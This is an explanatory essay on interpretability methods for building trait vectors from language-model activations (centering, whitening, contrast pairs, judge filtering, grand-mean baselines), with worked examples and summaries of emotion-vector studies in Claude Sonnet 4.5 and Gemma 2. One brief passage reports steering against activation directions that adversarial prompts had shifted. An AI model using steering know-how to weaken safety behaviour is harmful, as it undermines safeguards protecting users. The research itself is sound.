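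The shared component doesn't affect distances between activations, because subtracting the same mean from both leaves the distance unchanged. In UniAR, the average activation for happy images was 53 times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images. So the model's activations for images and text are far apart, regardless of which mean is subtracted.

### A gain overall and a loss within groups

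Researchers sometimes justify centering by showing that it brings a model's similarities closer to human data. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) shows how this can mislead. Robbani examines whether Mistral-7B represents demographic groups as similar when their opinions are similar. The study covers 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. The groups fall into six types, such as age with party or race with religion.

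For each pair of groups, Robbani computed two distances. The first measured how differently the groups answered the same questions in Pew Research Center surveys. The second was 1 minus the cosine between the model's activations for prompts describing the two groups. The rank correlation between the two lists of distances measures how closely the model's arrangement of the groups matches the surveys.

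The activations had a mean-norm ratio of 0.950. Robbani tried subtracting their mean, with these results at layer 17:

| Pairs of groups | Correlation before centering | Correlation after centering |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The overall correlation rose by 63%, but the correlation within each of the three types Robbani tested fell. This is possible because the overall figure also depends on how distances in one type compare with distances in another.

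Suppose the surveys give distances of 1, 2 and 3 for three pairs of groups in type A, and 4, 5 and 6 for three pairs in type B. Before centering, the model's distances are 4, 5 and 6 for A and 1, 2 and 3 for B. The order within each type matches the surveys perfectly, but the overall rank correlation is −0.54 because the model gives A larger distances than B. After centering, suppose the distances are 1, 3 and 2 for A and 4, 6 and 5 for B. The overall correlation rises to 0.89, while the correlation within each type drops from 1 to 0.5.

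Robbani wanted to compare groups of the same type, so did not adopt centering. The overall gain from centering appeared at all 32 layers. The losses within types are less certain because they are small (0.04 to 0.08) and come from one layer of one model, but they are still a good reason to check results within each type. For example, if someone tests a cosine-based measure of warmth on letters, chat messages and reviews together, centering could improve the overall result by correcting the differences between genres while making the order within each genre worse.

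### When the common part is not the problem

Centering can also make almost no difference. Sun and colleagues wrote 30 personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and field of interest. Three chat models played each persona in 15-turn conversations, and the researchers recorded the activation just before each reply. To identify the persona from an activation, they tried a linear probe trained on labelled activations. They also tried a lookup method, which used the personas of the ten labelled activations with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.

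| Method (AUROC) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine, all directions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine, ten directions taken from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine, ten directions of greatest variation | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Cosine missed much of what the probe detected in the same activations. Centering changed the cosine results by less than 0.005, and removing 1 to 25 of the main directions of variation didn't help either. Mistral-7B had the least anisotropy of the three models but the largest gap between probe and cosine, which also suggests that the common component didn't cause the gap.

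The last two rows of the table suggest a better explanation. A cosine is dominated by the directions in which activations differ most, and in these conversations most of those directions did not distinguish one persona from another. When Sun and colleagues kept only ten directions that the probe relied on, cosine recovered much of the loss.

Cosine doesn't always perform this poorly. With single sentences labelled by sentiment, keeping only the probe's directions helped little in one model and made the results worse in the other two. The probe's success may also reflect traces of the prompt's wording, because every conversation began with a prompt describing the persona and the same personas appeared in the training and test data.

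### What centering leaves in place

Subtracting a mean shifts all the activations by the same vector, so their positions relative to each other don't change. If one dimension varies twenty times as much as another, it still does afterwards.

Suppose that after centering, the first number in an activation reflects punctuation and the second reflects warmth. Four texts have the activations (20, 1), (20, −1), (−20, 1) and (−20, −1). The first two have opposite warmth but a cosine of 0.995. The first and third are equally warm but have a cosine of −0.995. In a large collection of such texts, the average cosine between random pairs would be about 0, the value expected without anisotropy, even though the cosine of nearly every pair depends mostly on punctuation.

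Timkey and van Schijndel encountered this problem when they compared cosines between words with human ratings of similarity. Subtracting the mean improved the match in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary enormously. Standardization, which subtracts the mean and then divides each dimension by its standard deviation, worked better and improved the match in almost every layer of every model. In the punctuation example, it turns the first three activations into (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first now has a cosine of 0 with each of the other two, because punctuation and warmth count equally.

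Centering doesn't remove confounds such as length. Before comparing programming languages, Diera and colleagues limited their data to programs of similar length. In the full data from Qwen2.5-Coder, a language's similarity to English descriptions correlated with the average length of its programs at up to 0.96 in absolute value.

A more drastic correction is to delete the main directions of variation, as Mu and Viswanath did. They suggested removing about one direction for every hundred dimensions, or seven in GPT-2. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that the best number varied. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, removing one direction did better than removing seven, and in GPT-2's last layer no number made a significant difference.

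Removing those directions may also remove the trait itself, if the trait lies along one of them. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the leading direction among the emotion vectors tracked how pleasant the emotions were, so removing it would have erased much of what they wanted to study. In other cases the main directions contain little of interest. Holmström and colleagues found layers in Qwen3-8B where two directions accounted for 98% of the variance. A classifier using only those two did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in, while one using the remaining directions was right at least 96% of the time.

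Whitening rescales the main directions instead of deleting them. Afterwards, the activations vary equally in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated:

**z** = Σ^(−1/2) (**x** − **m**)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Whitening can reveal a trait that large, irrelevant differences would otherwise hide, but it magnifies directions in which activations barely vary, and some of those contain only noise. It also needs a lot of data. Karny and colleagues generated 400 replies for each trait, and the activations of 400 replies vary in at most 399 of 4,096 directions. Whitening would have to divide by zero in the others, so researchers must either drop those directions or add a small constant to the variances, and either choice affects the results.

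Whitening activations and deleting directions of variation from them affect trait scores quite differently from centering, which leaves a mean-difference vector **v** unchanged. Whitening both the activations and **v** gives the same scores, apart from scale, as keeping the centered activations and replacing **v** with Σ⁻¹**v**. Deleting directions from the activations gives the same scores as deleting them from **v**. Both corrections can therefore change the ranking of texts.

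Suppose warm texts happen to contain more punctuation than cold ones, so that **v** is (4, 2), where the first component is punctuation and the second is warmth. In the four texts above, punctuation has a variance of 400 and warmth a variance of 1. Whitening with those variances changes **v** to (0.01, 2), which is almost entirely warmth. But if the two variances were swapped, because the reference texts varied widely in warmth and hardly at all in punctuation, the result would be (4, 0.005), and the "warmth" score would measure almost only punctuation.

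## Contrasting a trait with its opposite

Subtracting one mean from another cancels only what the two sets of activations share equally, so the quality of a trait vector depends mainly on how well the sets match apart from the trait. Karny and colleagues matched theirs by having a model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, and most researchers do something similar.

### Building the two sides

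Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this approach to build a vector for altruism and study how Qwen 2.5-7B plays economic games. Their questions were 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers. A judge model rated the altruism of every answer from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested one below 50.

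If **p** is the average activation over the tokens of an altruistic answer and **n** the average for its self-interested partner, the trait vector is

**v** = average of (**p** − **n**) over all pairs

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the pairs would not change the vector. Pairing matters because it controls which texts are in the two sets. If the judge removed single answers instead of pairs, it might reject nearly all the self-interested answers about sick children but keep the altruistic ones. The "altruism" vector would then point partly toward the topic of sick children.

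### What cancels and what remains

Imagine that each activation is the sum of a common part, a topic part, a trait part and a style part. If the two sides cover the same topics, the subtraction leaves

**μ**₊ − **μ**₋ = (trait₊ − trait₋) + (style₊ − style₋)

where **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ are the means of the two sides and each term on the right is also an average. The topic part can vary enormously from text to text and still cancel, because only its average matters. A small difference in style stays in the vector if it consistently favours one side.

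Subtracting one set of stories from its opposite can cancel a shared component as large as the difference that remains. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote both stories of each pair from the same situation. To measure how much the situation contributed, they averaged a concept's two sets of stories, subtracted the average of all stories, and compared the result with the difference between the two sets. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the two vectors had nearly the same length and were almost at right angles. Had they compared just one of a concept's sets with the average of all stories, the situation would have outweighed the contrast by almost two to one.

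Most contrasts are less carefully matched. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sides often differ in length, syntax, wording, answer format and the way the prompt frames the task.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted such a difference on purpose. For ten concepts they built one set of examples with the natural mix of topics and another, equally large, in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The vectors from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction. Their steering score, which combines expression of the concept with relevance and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction raised it to 0.583, so the concept was still there underneath. (Xenos and colleagues measured each concept against the average of all the concepts, but an unbalanced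 topic would enter a contrast with a named opposite in the same way.)

Sometimes the imbalance is harder to notice. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. The natural contrast is the model's activations on its successes minus those on its failures. But if it fails mainly on contradictions, the successes are mostly entailments, and the vector approximates entailment minus contradiction. Adding it may simply push the model toward answering "entailment". An honesty vector would have the same flaw if most of the honest answers in the data were "no" and most of the lies were "yes".

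Balancing the answers would fix that example. The solution is less clear when the trait itself produces the difference. Warm replies may be longer because reassuring someone takes more words, and a researcher who makes all the replies the same length may end up comparing unusually short warm replies with padded cold ones.

### What a judge's filter does

Researchers often filter replies because models don't always express what the prompt asks for. Geng and colleagues showed 100 replies to four people who did not know which end of a trait scale the prompt had called for. The readers saw a clear leaning in 79% of the replies. *Persona Matters* (2026), a typical example of filtering, keeps a reply if a judge model gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.

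A filter that keeps the clearest examples increases the distance between the two means, but it can also turn the vector toward other features that raise the judge's rating. Suppose each reply has a score for warmth and a score for exclamation marks. Among the replies to each prompt, the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Warmth averages 1 for the warm prompt and −1 for the cold prompt, while exclamation marks average 0 for both. The judge's rating is the sum of the two scores.

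| Replies kept | Difference in warmth | Difference in exclamation marks | Score of a reply with warmth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Warm replies rated above 0, cold below 0 | 2.58 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Warm replies rated above 1, cold below −1 | 3.13 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The last column shows where the same warm reply, with an average number of exclamation marks, falls each time. Its position is measured from the midpoint between the two means, in units of the gap between them. As the filter becomes stricter, this ordinary reply scores as less and less warm. The vector also gains a component for exclamation marks, which were perfectly balanced before filtering.

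Studies of people have a similar problem. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* explains that choosing participants from the extremes of a scale inflates real correlations but leaves true zeros at zero. Likewise, a feature of the replies that is unrelated to the judge's ratings would stay balanced.

Whether a judge rewards the wrong features has to be tested on more than easy cases. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) checked its judge against human readers using pairs in which the judge had rated one text below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs is little evidence that the judge is reliable for replies rated 45 or 55, which a cut-off at 50 would put in opposite groups.

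Filtering can also leave no responses to average on one side of the contrast. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples of the trait when the system prompt contained the word "evil". Because this left no positive examples, the researchers took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and tested it in the original.

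### Other ways to find the direction

A researcher with two sets of activations could also use logistic regression, which looks for the weights **w** and intercept b that best predict the side each text belongs to. It uses every text, whereas the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two sides. Another option is the corrected difference

Σ⁻¹(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

Linear discriminant analysis gives the same scores as whitening, apart from scale, if Σ is the covariance of each side's activations around that side's mean.

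Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain how these methods can disagree even when the data contain no confound. In a two-number version of their argument, one unit of warmth moves an activation by (1, 0) and one unit of length moves it by (1, 1). Warm texts have a warmth of 1 and cold texts −1. Long texts have a length of 2 and short texts −2. The four kinds of text are then:

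- long and warm: (3, 2)
- short and warm: (−1, −2)
- long and cold: (1, 2)
- short and cold: (−3, −2)

| Lengths in the data | Mean difference | Direction from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each side is long | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Three quarters of warm texts and one quarter of cold texts are long | (4, 2) | (1, −1) |
| All warm texts are long, all cold texts short | (6, 4) | (3, 2) |

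When text lengths are balanced, the mean difference recovers the warmth direction exactly, but projecting onto it measures warmth poorly. A long cold text projects to 1 and a short warm text to −1, because length also shifts activations along this direction. Logistic regression separates warm from cold perfectly, but its direction, (1, −1), equals two units of warmth minus one unit of length, so steering with it would also make the text shorter.

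When warm texts tend to be longer, the mean difference points partly toward length, while logistic regression uses the exceptions to learn that length doesn't matter. If there are no exceptions, neither method can separate warmth from length. The corrected difference gives nearly the same directions as logistic regression in all three cases, provided the data include a little random variation, because otherwise Σ has no inverse.

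Marks and Tegmark tested directions for true and false statements in two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Logistic regression and the mean difference classified statements with similar accuracy, at least in the larger models. They then added each direction to the activations for false statements and checked whether the model now labelled them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions learned from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage of the mean difference may depend heavily on the model.

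The angle between the mean difference and the logistic regression direction also depends on the trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between them of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The two sides overlapped most for honesty in the Qwen model, so logistic regression had to turn further from the line between the means to separate them.

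*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the corrected difference points the same way as the plain difference only if the plain difference is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that it lies along one of the natural axes of variation within the two sides. It also proves that the cosine between the two differences is at least 1/κ, where κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. In real activations κ can exceed a million, so this guarantee is very weak.

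All these methods need two labels. If every text has a graded score instead, researchers can use ordinary linear regression, as *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* did with 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item questionnaire as each character, which gave a score for each of five traits. The advantage of using all the scores, rather than only the two extremes, is that characters in the middle also influence the direction.

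The paper averaged the activations of all characters with the same score before fitting. Ten items with five possible answers allow only 41 different totals, so the regression had to determine 8,192 weights from at most 41 averages. Infinitely many directions fit such data perfectly, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. The directions also separated adjectives, such as those for extraverts from those for introverts, which is better evidence. They also shifted the model's choices between fixed statements but had limited influence on open-ended writing.

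Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how regression relates to the mean difference. Fitting an intercept is equivalent to centering both the activations and the scores. After that, the weight on each main direction of variation is

weight = covariance with the score / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of texts and λ is a penalty on large weights, as used in ridge regression. Without a penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone, so a direction in which activations barely vary can get a huge weight because of a chance correlation. With a very large penalty, the variance hardly matters and **w** follows the covariance. For two labels, the covariance points along **μ**₊ − **μ**₋. The penalty therefore moves the result gradually from the corrected difference to the plain one.

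To see which penalty strength gives a direction that the model uses, Emneby and colleagues fitted directions that predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations for 8,000 names. They then replaced one person's position along the direction with another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The direction fitted without a penalty predicted birth years best on the data it was fitted to, but swapping positions along it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained on the swaps. Too large a penalty made the results worse. Birth year is a much simpler property than warmth, but the experiment gives a good reason not to choose a trait vector by its accuracy alone.

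### The Feature Stories study

Scherbakov and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, is the largest test of the plain mean difference described here. The researchers supplied a one- or two-sentence description for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. Two language models then wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations for each combination. The resulting dataset, Feature Stories, contains 1,000 stories per side of each pair, or 2,072,000 in all, and cost about $500 to generate. The researchers extracted vectors from the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

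The vectors built from only eight stories per side separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors for the same pair, each built from a separate set of eight stories per side, had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93.

A simple model of random error explains these cosines. If the squared length of the error is r times that of the true vector, two independent estimates have a cosine of about 1/(1 + r). A cosine of 0.43 means that r is about 1.3, so the error is longer than the true vector. With 16 times as many stories, r is divided by 16 and the model predicts a cosine of 0.92, in line with the measurements. Classification works with far fewer stories because the error is scattered over thousands of directions, and a new story's projections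 onto them mostly cancel.

With 250 stories per side, the same formula predicts a cosine of 0.96, but Scherbakov and colleagues found about 0.99. These larger sets kept paired stories together, while the small samples drew the two sides separately. Keeping the pairs together probably removed much of the remaining error.

So a small set of texts may be enough to detect a trait but not to compare trait vectors. Vectors for warmth and empathy built from eight stories per side could have a cosine of 0.45 even if the underlying directions were almost the same. With the full data, warmth against coldness and empathy against indifference have a cosine of 0.94 in Qwen3-8B. Filtering can leave sets nearly as small as eight. *The Assistant Axis* generated 1,200 replies for each role, had a judge sort them into full, partial and no role-play, and built separate vectors for full and partial role-play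 when the category had at least ten replies.

Some pairs need more stories than others to produce a stable direction. The vectors for truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and egoism against altruism were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in every model. Vectors generally stabilized more slowly when the two sides used similar words.

More stories of the same kind can't remove differences between kinds of story. The researchers built vectors without one language, genre or story generator, then compared them with vectors built only from the missing group:

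| Group left out | AUROC on that group's stories | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One story generator | 0.993–0.998 | about 0.87 |

A cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees. Chance can't account for much of that angle, since each generator wrote 500 stories per side and random halves of the full data agreed at 0.994 or better. The near-perfect AUROCs are weak evidence of any grasp of the concept, because a simple classifier that used only word frequencies reached a median of 0.986 on the English stories.

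Scherbakov and colleagues also presented the same stories in five formats, for example as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply. For Qwen3-8B, average cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. The vectors that changed direction most concerned how a reply is produced and presented, including verbosity, calibrated certainty and whether the speaker mentions being trained. These still scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the study's measure of agreement across chat formats, compared with medians of 0.94 to 0.97 for all pairs. The vector contrasting comforting with tormenting was among the most stable.

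The researchers' explanation is that a new format changes the text's register, which rotates the directions that encode register. This fits the result for verbosity, but the formality–casualness pair was among the six most stable, even though it is perhaps the clearest case of register.

Tests outside the stories gave more mixed results. The researchers searched 128,000 real chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for the texts that scored highest on each side of each pair. A judge model found at least one clear example for every pair in every model. But only about half of the top-scoring texts contained a passage the judge accepted, so a high score on a single text is fairly weak evidence for the concept.

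Steering worked for most pairs. At the best settings, the average score for expression, relevance and fluency was 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers steered against the safety-related directions that adversarial prompts had shifted. This reduced a measure of harmful output from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering along random directions at the same strength reduced it to 0.377, so part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

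### Naming the opposite

In Scherbakov and colleagues' view, a concept such as "calm" has no direction until someone names its opposite. A toy example with two numbers, pleasantness and arousal, supports this. In the example, calm texts are at (1, −1), anxious texts at (−1, 1), excited texts at (1, 1) and gloomy texts at (−1, −1). Calm minus anxious is (2, −2), while calm minus excited is (0, −2). The scores below are scaled so that the midpoint of each contrast is 0 and its two ends are 1 and −1.

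| Text | Calm against anxious | Calm against excited |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 |
| Gloomy | 0 | 1 |
| Excited | 0 | −1 |
| Anxious | −1 | −1 |

A gloomy text scores as high on calmness as a calm one when calm is contrasted with excitement, but only halfway between anxious and calm when it is contrasted with anxiety. A claim that a model became calmer during a conversation could therefore be true on one measure and false on the other.

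Something like this seems to have happened in one of the study's examples. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the future would be better or worse than today, while steering it toward calm with a vector that contrasted calm with fear. Its answer began "I'm excited to share", which expresses a reasonable opposite of fear but not much calm.

The two calm vectors in the toy example have a cosine of 0.71, partly because both are computed from the same calm texts. Their similarity alone therefore doesn't show a common core of calmness. If the average activations for calm, anxious and excited texts were equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors would have a cosine of 0.5. Only a cosine above 0.5 suggests that the anxious and excited texts have something in common beyond being compared with the same calm texts.

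Scherbakov and colleagues also present named opposites as a way to keep general pleasantness out of a vector. They say measuring calm against the average of many emotions, most of them negative, gives a result that largely follows pleasantness. Their own vectors have a milder form of the same problem. Across all 1,036, the leading shared direction ran from pleasant to unpleasant and accounted for 23–25% of the total squared length in each model. People tend to name opposites that are worse than the concept, as with trust and betrayal, so pleasantness doesn't cancel.

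The comparison need not be an opposite at all. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, which contrasts positive with negative sentiment, from **μ**₊ − **μ**₀, which contrasts positive sentiment with text that expresses none. The two are related by

**μ**₊ − **μ**₋ = (**μ**₊ − **μ**₀) − (**μ**₋ − **μ**₀)

If positive and negative sentiment move activations in exactly opposite directions from neutral text, contrasting positive text with negative text gives the same direction as contrasting it with neutral text. Otherwise, the vector from negative to positive text mixes two separate changes, and a text's score can rise because it has more of the trait or because it has less of the opposite.

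For example, on Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, answers given without instructions scored about the same as answers given under instructions to be selfish. In a game where the model could give away part of $100, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism. Steering away from altruism had weaker effects, and strong steering in that direction made the model more generous in two of the games.

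Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not be the reverse of altruism in its activations. A gift of $15 is compatible with the first explanation. The extra generosity fits the second better, although such strong steering also made the answers less coherent. If the second is right, a low score on this vector indicates a lack of altruism, but the answer could be either indifferent or selfish.

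## Contrasting one category with the average of many

Calm has at least two reasonable opposites, but it is hard to say what the opposite of nostalgia or surprise would be. A researcher with a long list of emotions can avoid the question by comparing each emotion with the average of them all. If **μ**ₖ is the mean activation on texts about category k, and there are n categories, then

**v**ₖ = **μ**ₖ − **μ̄**, with **μ̄** = (**μ**₁ + **μ**₂ + … + **μ**ₙ) / n

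Researchers call **μ̄** the grand mean. Using it as the baseline avoids having to name an opposite for each of the 171 categories, but it makes every vector depend on which categories are included.

### What the formula implies

The vector for a category is also the average of its differences from every category on the list:

**v**ₖ = average of (**μ**ₖ − **μ**ⱼ) over all j

The vector for nostalgia therefore contrasts it with joy, rage, boredom and everything else at once, giving each the same weight.

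The vectors always add up to zero:

**v**₁ + … + **v**ₙ = (**μ**₁ + … + **μ**ₙ) − n**μ̄** = 0

For any activation **h**, the dot products **h** · **v**ₖ then add up to zero as well, so a text cannot score high on every emotion. A furious tirade and a bus timetable will have different emotions at the top, but the average of the 171 dot products is zero for both. Whatever all the emotion texts share has cancelled, including the fact that they are emotional. (Scaling every vector to length 1 makes the balance inexact but doesn't bring back what the subtraction removed.)

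Someone might object that each category is part of its own reference. Using the mean of the other n − 1 categories instead gives

**μ**ₖ − (n**μ̄** − **μ**ₖ) / (n − 1) = **v**ₖ · n / (n − 1)

This is the same direction, only longer: by 25% for a list of five, and by 0.6% for a list of 171.

The difference between two of the vectors doesn't depend on the list at all, because the grand mean cancels:

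**v**ₖ − **v**ⱼ = **μ**ₖ − **μ**ⱼ

Subtracting the fear vector from the calm vector gives the ordinary mean difference between calm and fearful texts, regardless of which other categories the researcher included in the average. A single vector used alone depends on those categories.

### A list of five and a list of seven

Suppose each emotion's mean activation were a single number for how pleasant the emotion is (its valence). The grand mean of the first five emotions below is −1. Adding two pleasant emotions raises it to about 0.14.

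| Emotion | Valence | Score, list of five | Score, list of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | +2 | +0.86 |
| Happy | 3 | +4 | +2.86 |
| Sad | −3 | −2 | −3.14 |
| Angry | −3 | −2 | −3.14 |
| Afraid | −3 | −2 | −3.14 |
| Proud | 3 | not on the list | +2.86 |
| Loving | 3 | not on the list | +2.86 |

Calm drops from +2 to +0.86 although nothing about the calm texts has changed. It is still 2 below happy and 4 above sad.

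When each activation is a single number, changing the list of emotions can only shift the zero point. With a second number, it can also change the vector's direction. Suppose the second number is arousal, or intensity, and it is −3 for calm, 1 for happy, −2 for sad, 2 for angry and afraid, 1 for proud and −1 for loving. Mean arousal is then 0 for both lists. The calm vector is (2, −3) with five emotions and (0.86, −3) with seven, so the longer list gives pleasantness less than half as much weight.

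| Text | Valence, arousal | Dot product with calm, list of five | Dot product with calm, list of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | (3, 1) | 3 | −0.43 |
| Sad | (−3, −2) | 0 | 3.43 |

Happy texts rank as calmer than sad ones with the first list, but the order reverses with the second. Changing the list therefore changes the direction for the same concept, just as changing the named opposite does in the pairs that Scherbakov and colleagues used.

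In general, adding m categories with mean **a** to a list of n changes every vector by the same amount:

(**μ̄** − **a**) · m / (n + m)

One more emotion hardly matters on a list of 171, but the overall mix does.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used the same method for mathematical concepts rather than emotions, building vectors for 201 of them, including groups, metric spaces and proof by induction. Subtracting the average over all the concepts removed a large component that the vectors would have shared if Gangloff had compared each concept with a single baseline corpus. The resulting vectors reflected how closely two structures are related by definition, but not which of them includes the other.

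A different kind of vector did capture inclusion. Gangloff built it from questions about particular objects and subtracted the mean over questions about objects that were not examples of the structure. The result shows that the models represented something the original vectors missed. Because the texts, the token and the reference all changed at once, it doesn't show that using the grand mean caused the original vectors to miss it.

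### The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026) made the average of many categories widely known as a reference. The study built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each emotion, the model itself wrote paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion was present. They then recorded activations about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged these results over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the mean across emotions,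 and removed the main directions of variation among neutral dialogues.

The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the effects of topic cancel on average. Anything else that accompanies one emotion more than the others, such as racing hearts in stories about fear, remains.

Several tests suggest that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one, a cheerful user reports that a dose of Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, the score for "terrified" rose in the later layers. Because the test compares two prompts that differ by only one digit, the choice of zero can't explain the rise.

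Another result depends more on where zero is set. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as an eviction notice for "desperate". All twelve activated the "loving" vector, which the researchers consider consistent with a tendency to respond with empathy. But subtracting the grand mean when building a vector leaves the activation being scored unchanged, so a vector can score high on almost any prompt.

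*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found offsets of this kind in a similar test on Google's Gemma 2 27B. Each vector had its own large offset, so the right emotion did not have the highest raw score for any of the twelve prompts. Subtracting each vector's average score over the prompts put the right emotion among the top 15 every time, but the paper treats this only as a clue because the correction came after the planned test had failed.

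Better evidence for empathy in Claude comes from eight other prompts, in which the user's mood differed from the mood a good reply would have. The "loving" score rose between the end of the user's message and the last token before the reply. A constant offset can't produce this rise, but the difference in tokens might, because the first position holds a full stop and the second a colon.

In the same eight prompts, emotion scores at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with scores just before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores just before the reply predicted the emotion of the reply itself (r = 0.87). Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They looked for a lasting emotional state attached to Claude or another speaker and did not find one, so even a very accurate score is a poor basis for calling the model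 happy or anxious in general.

The researchers also applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separated serene emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a set of human ratings from 1977, positions on the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and positions on the second with rated arousal at 0.66. Since PCA uses only the differences between emotions, the results would be the same without subtracting the grand mean, though they can still depend on which emotions are included.

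### The same 171 words in another model

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (September 2026) tests whether this structure appears outside Claude. It uses the base version of Gemma 2 27B and keeps the original emotion words, topics, story prompt and relative depth. Anthropic had not released the original stories, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new ones. In a hand-checked sample of 300, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

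Because Claude wrote the stories in both studies, the studies differ mainly in the model that processes them. This also limits the conclusion to how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
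| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The two models look very similar. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference between the models' correlations may be due to chance.

Despite the close match on arousal, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* doesn't count it as replicated, because it was much less stable than valence. The components in the table come from all 171 emotions, and the 45 rated ones are used only for the comparison with people. When the PCA used just those 45, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, it failed to line up about two times in three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Even with all 171 emotions, arousal lined up consistently with the second component only from layer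 27 of 46 onward.

PCA ranks directions by how much the emotions on the list differ along them. Even with all 171 emotions, Gemma's second and third components were close, at 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, so a different selection of emotions can easily swap their order.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, confirms this in six Gemma 2 models, which cover three sizes, each with and without chat training. With the 45 emotions, arousal moved to the third component in all six models, where it correlated with human ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. The second and third components were nearly tied, and when Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions a thousand times, arousal appeared on the second component in 25–36% of the draws, depending on the model.

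The models still had an arousal axis, but its position among the components had changed. An arousal score defined as "the second component" may therefore start to measure something else if the list of emotions is shortened. A score based on named emotions, such as furious minus serene, avoids this because the difference between two vectors doesn't depend on the list.

### A list with more fear than warmth

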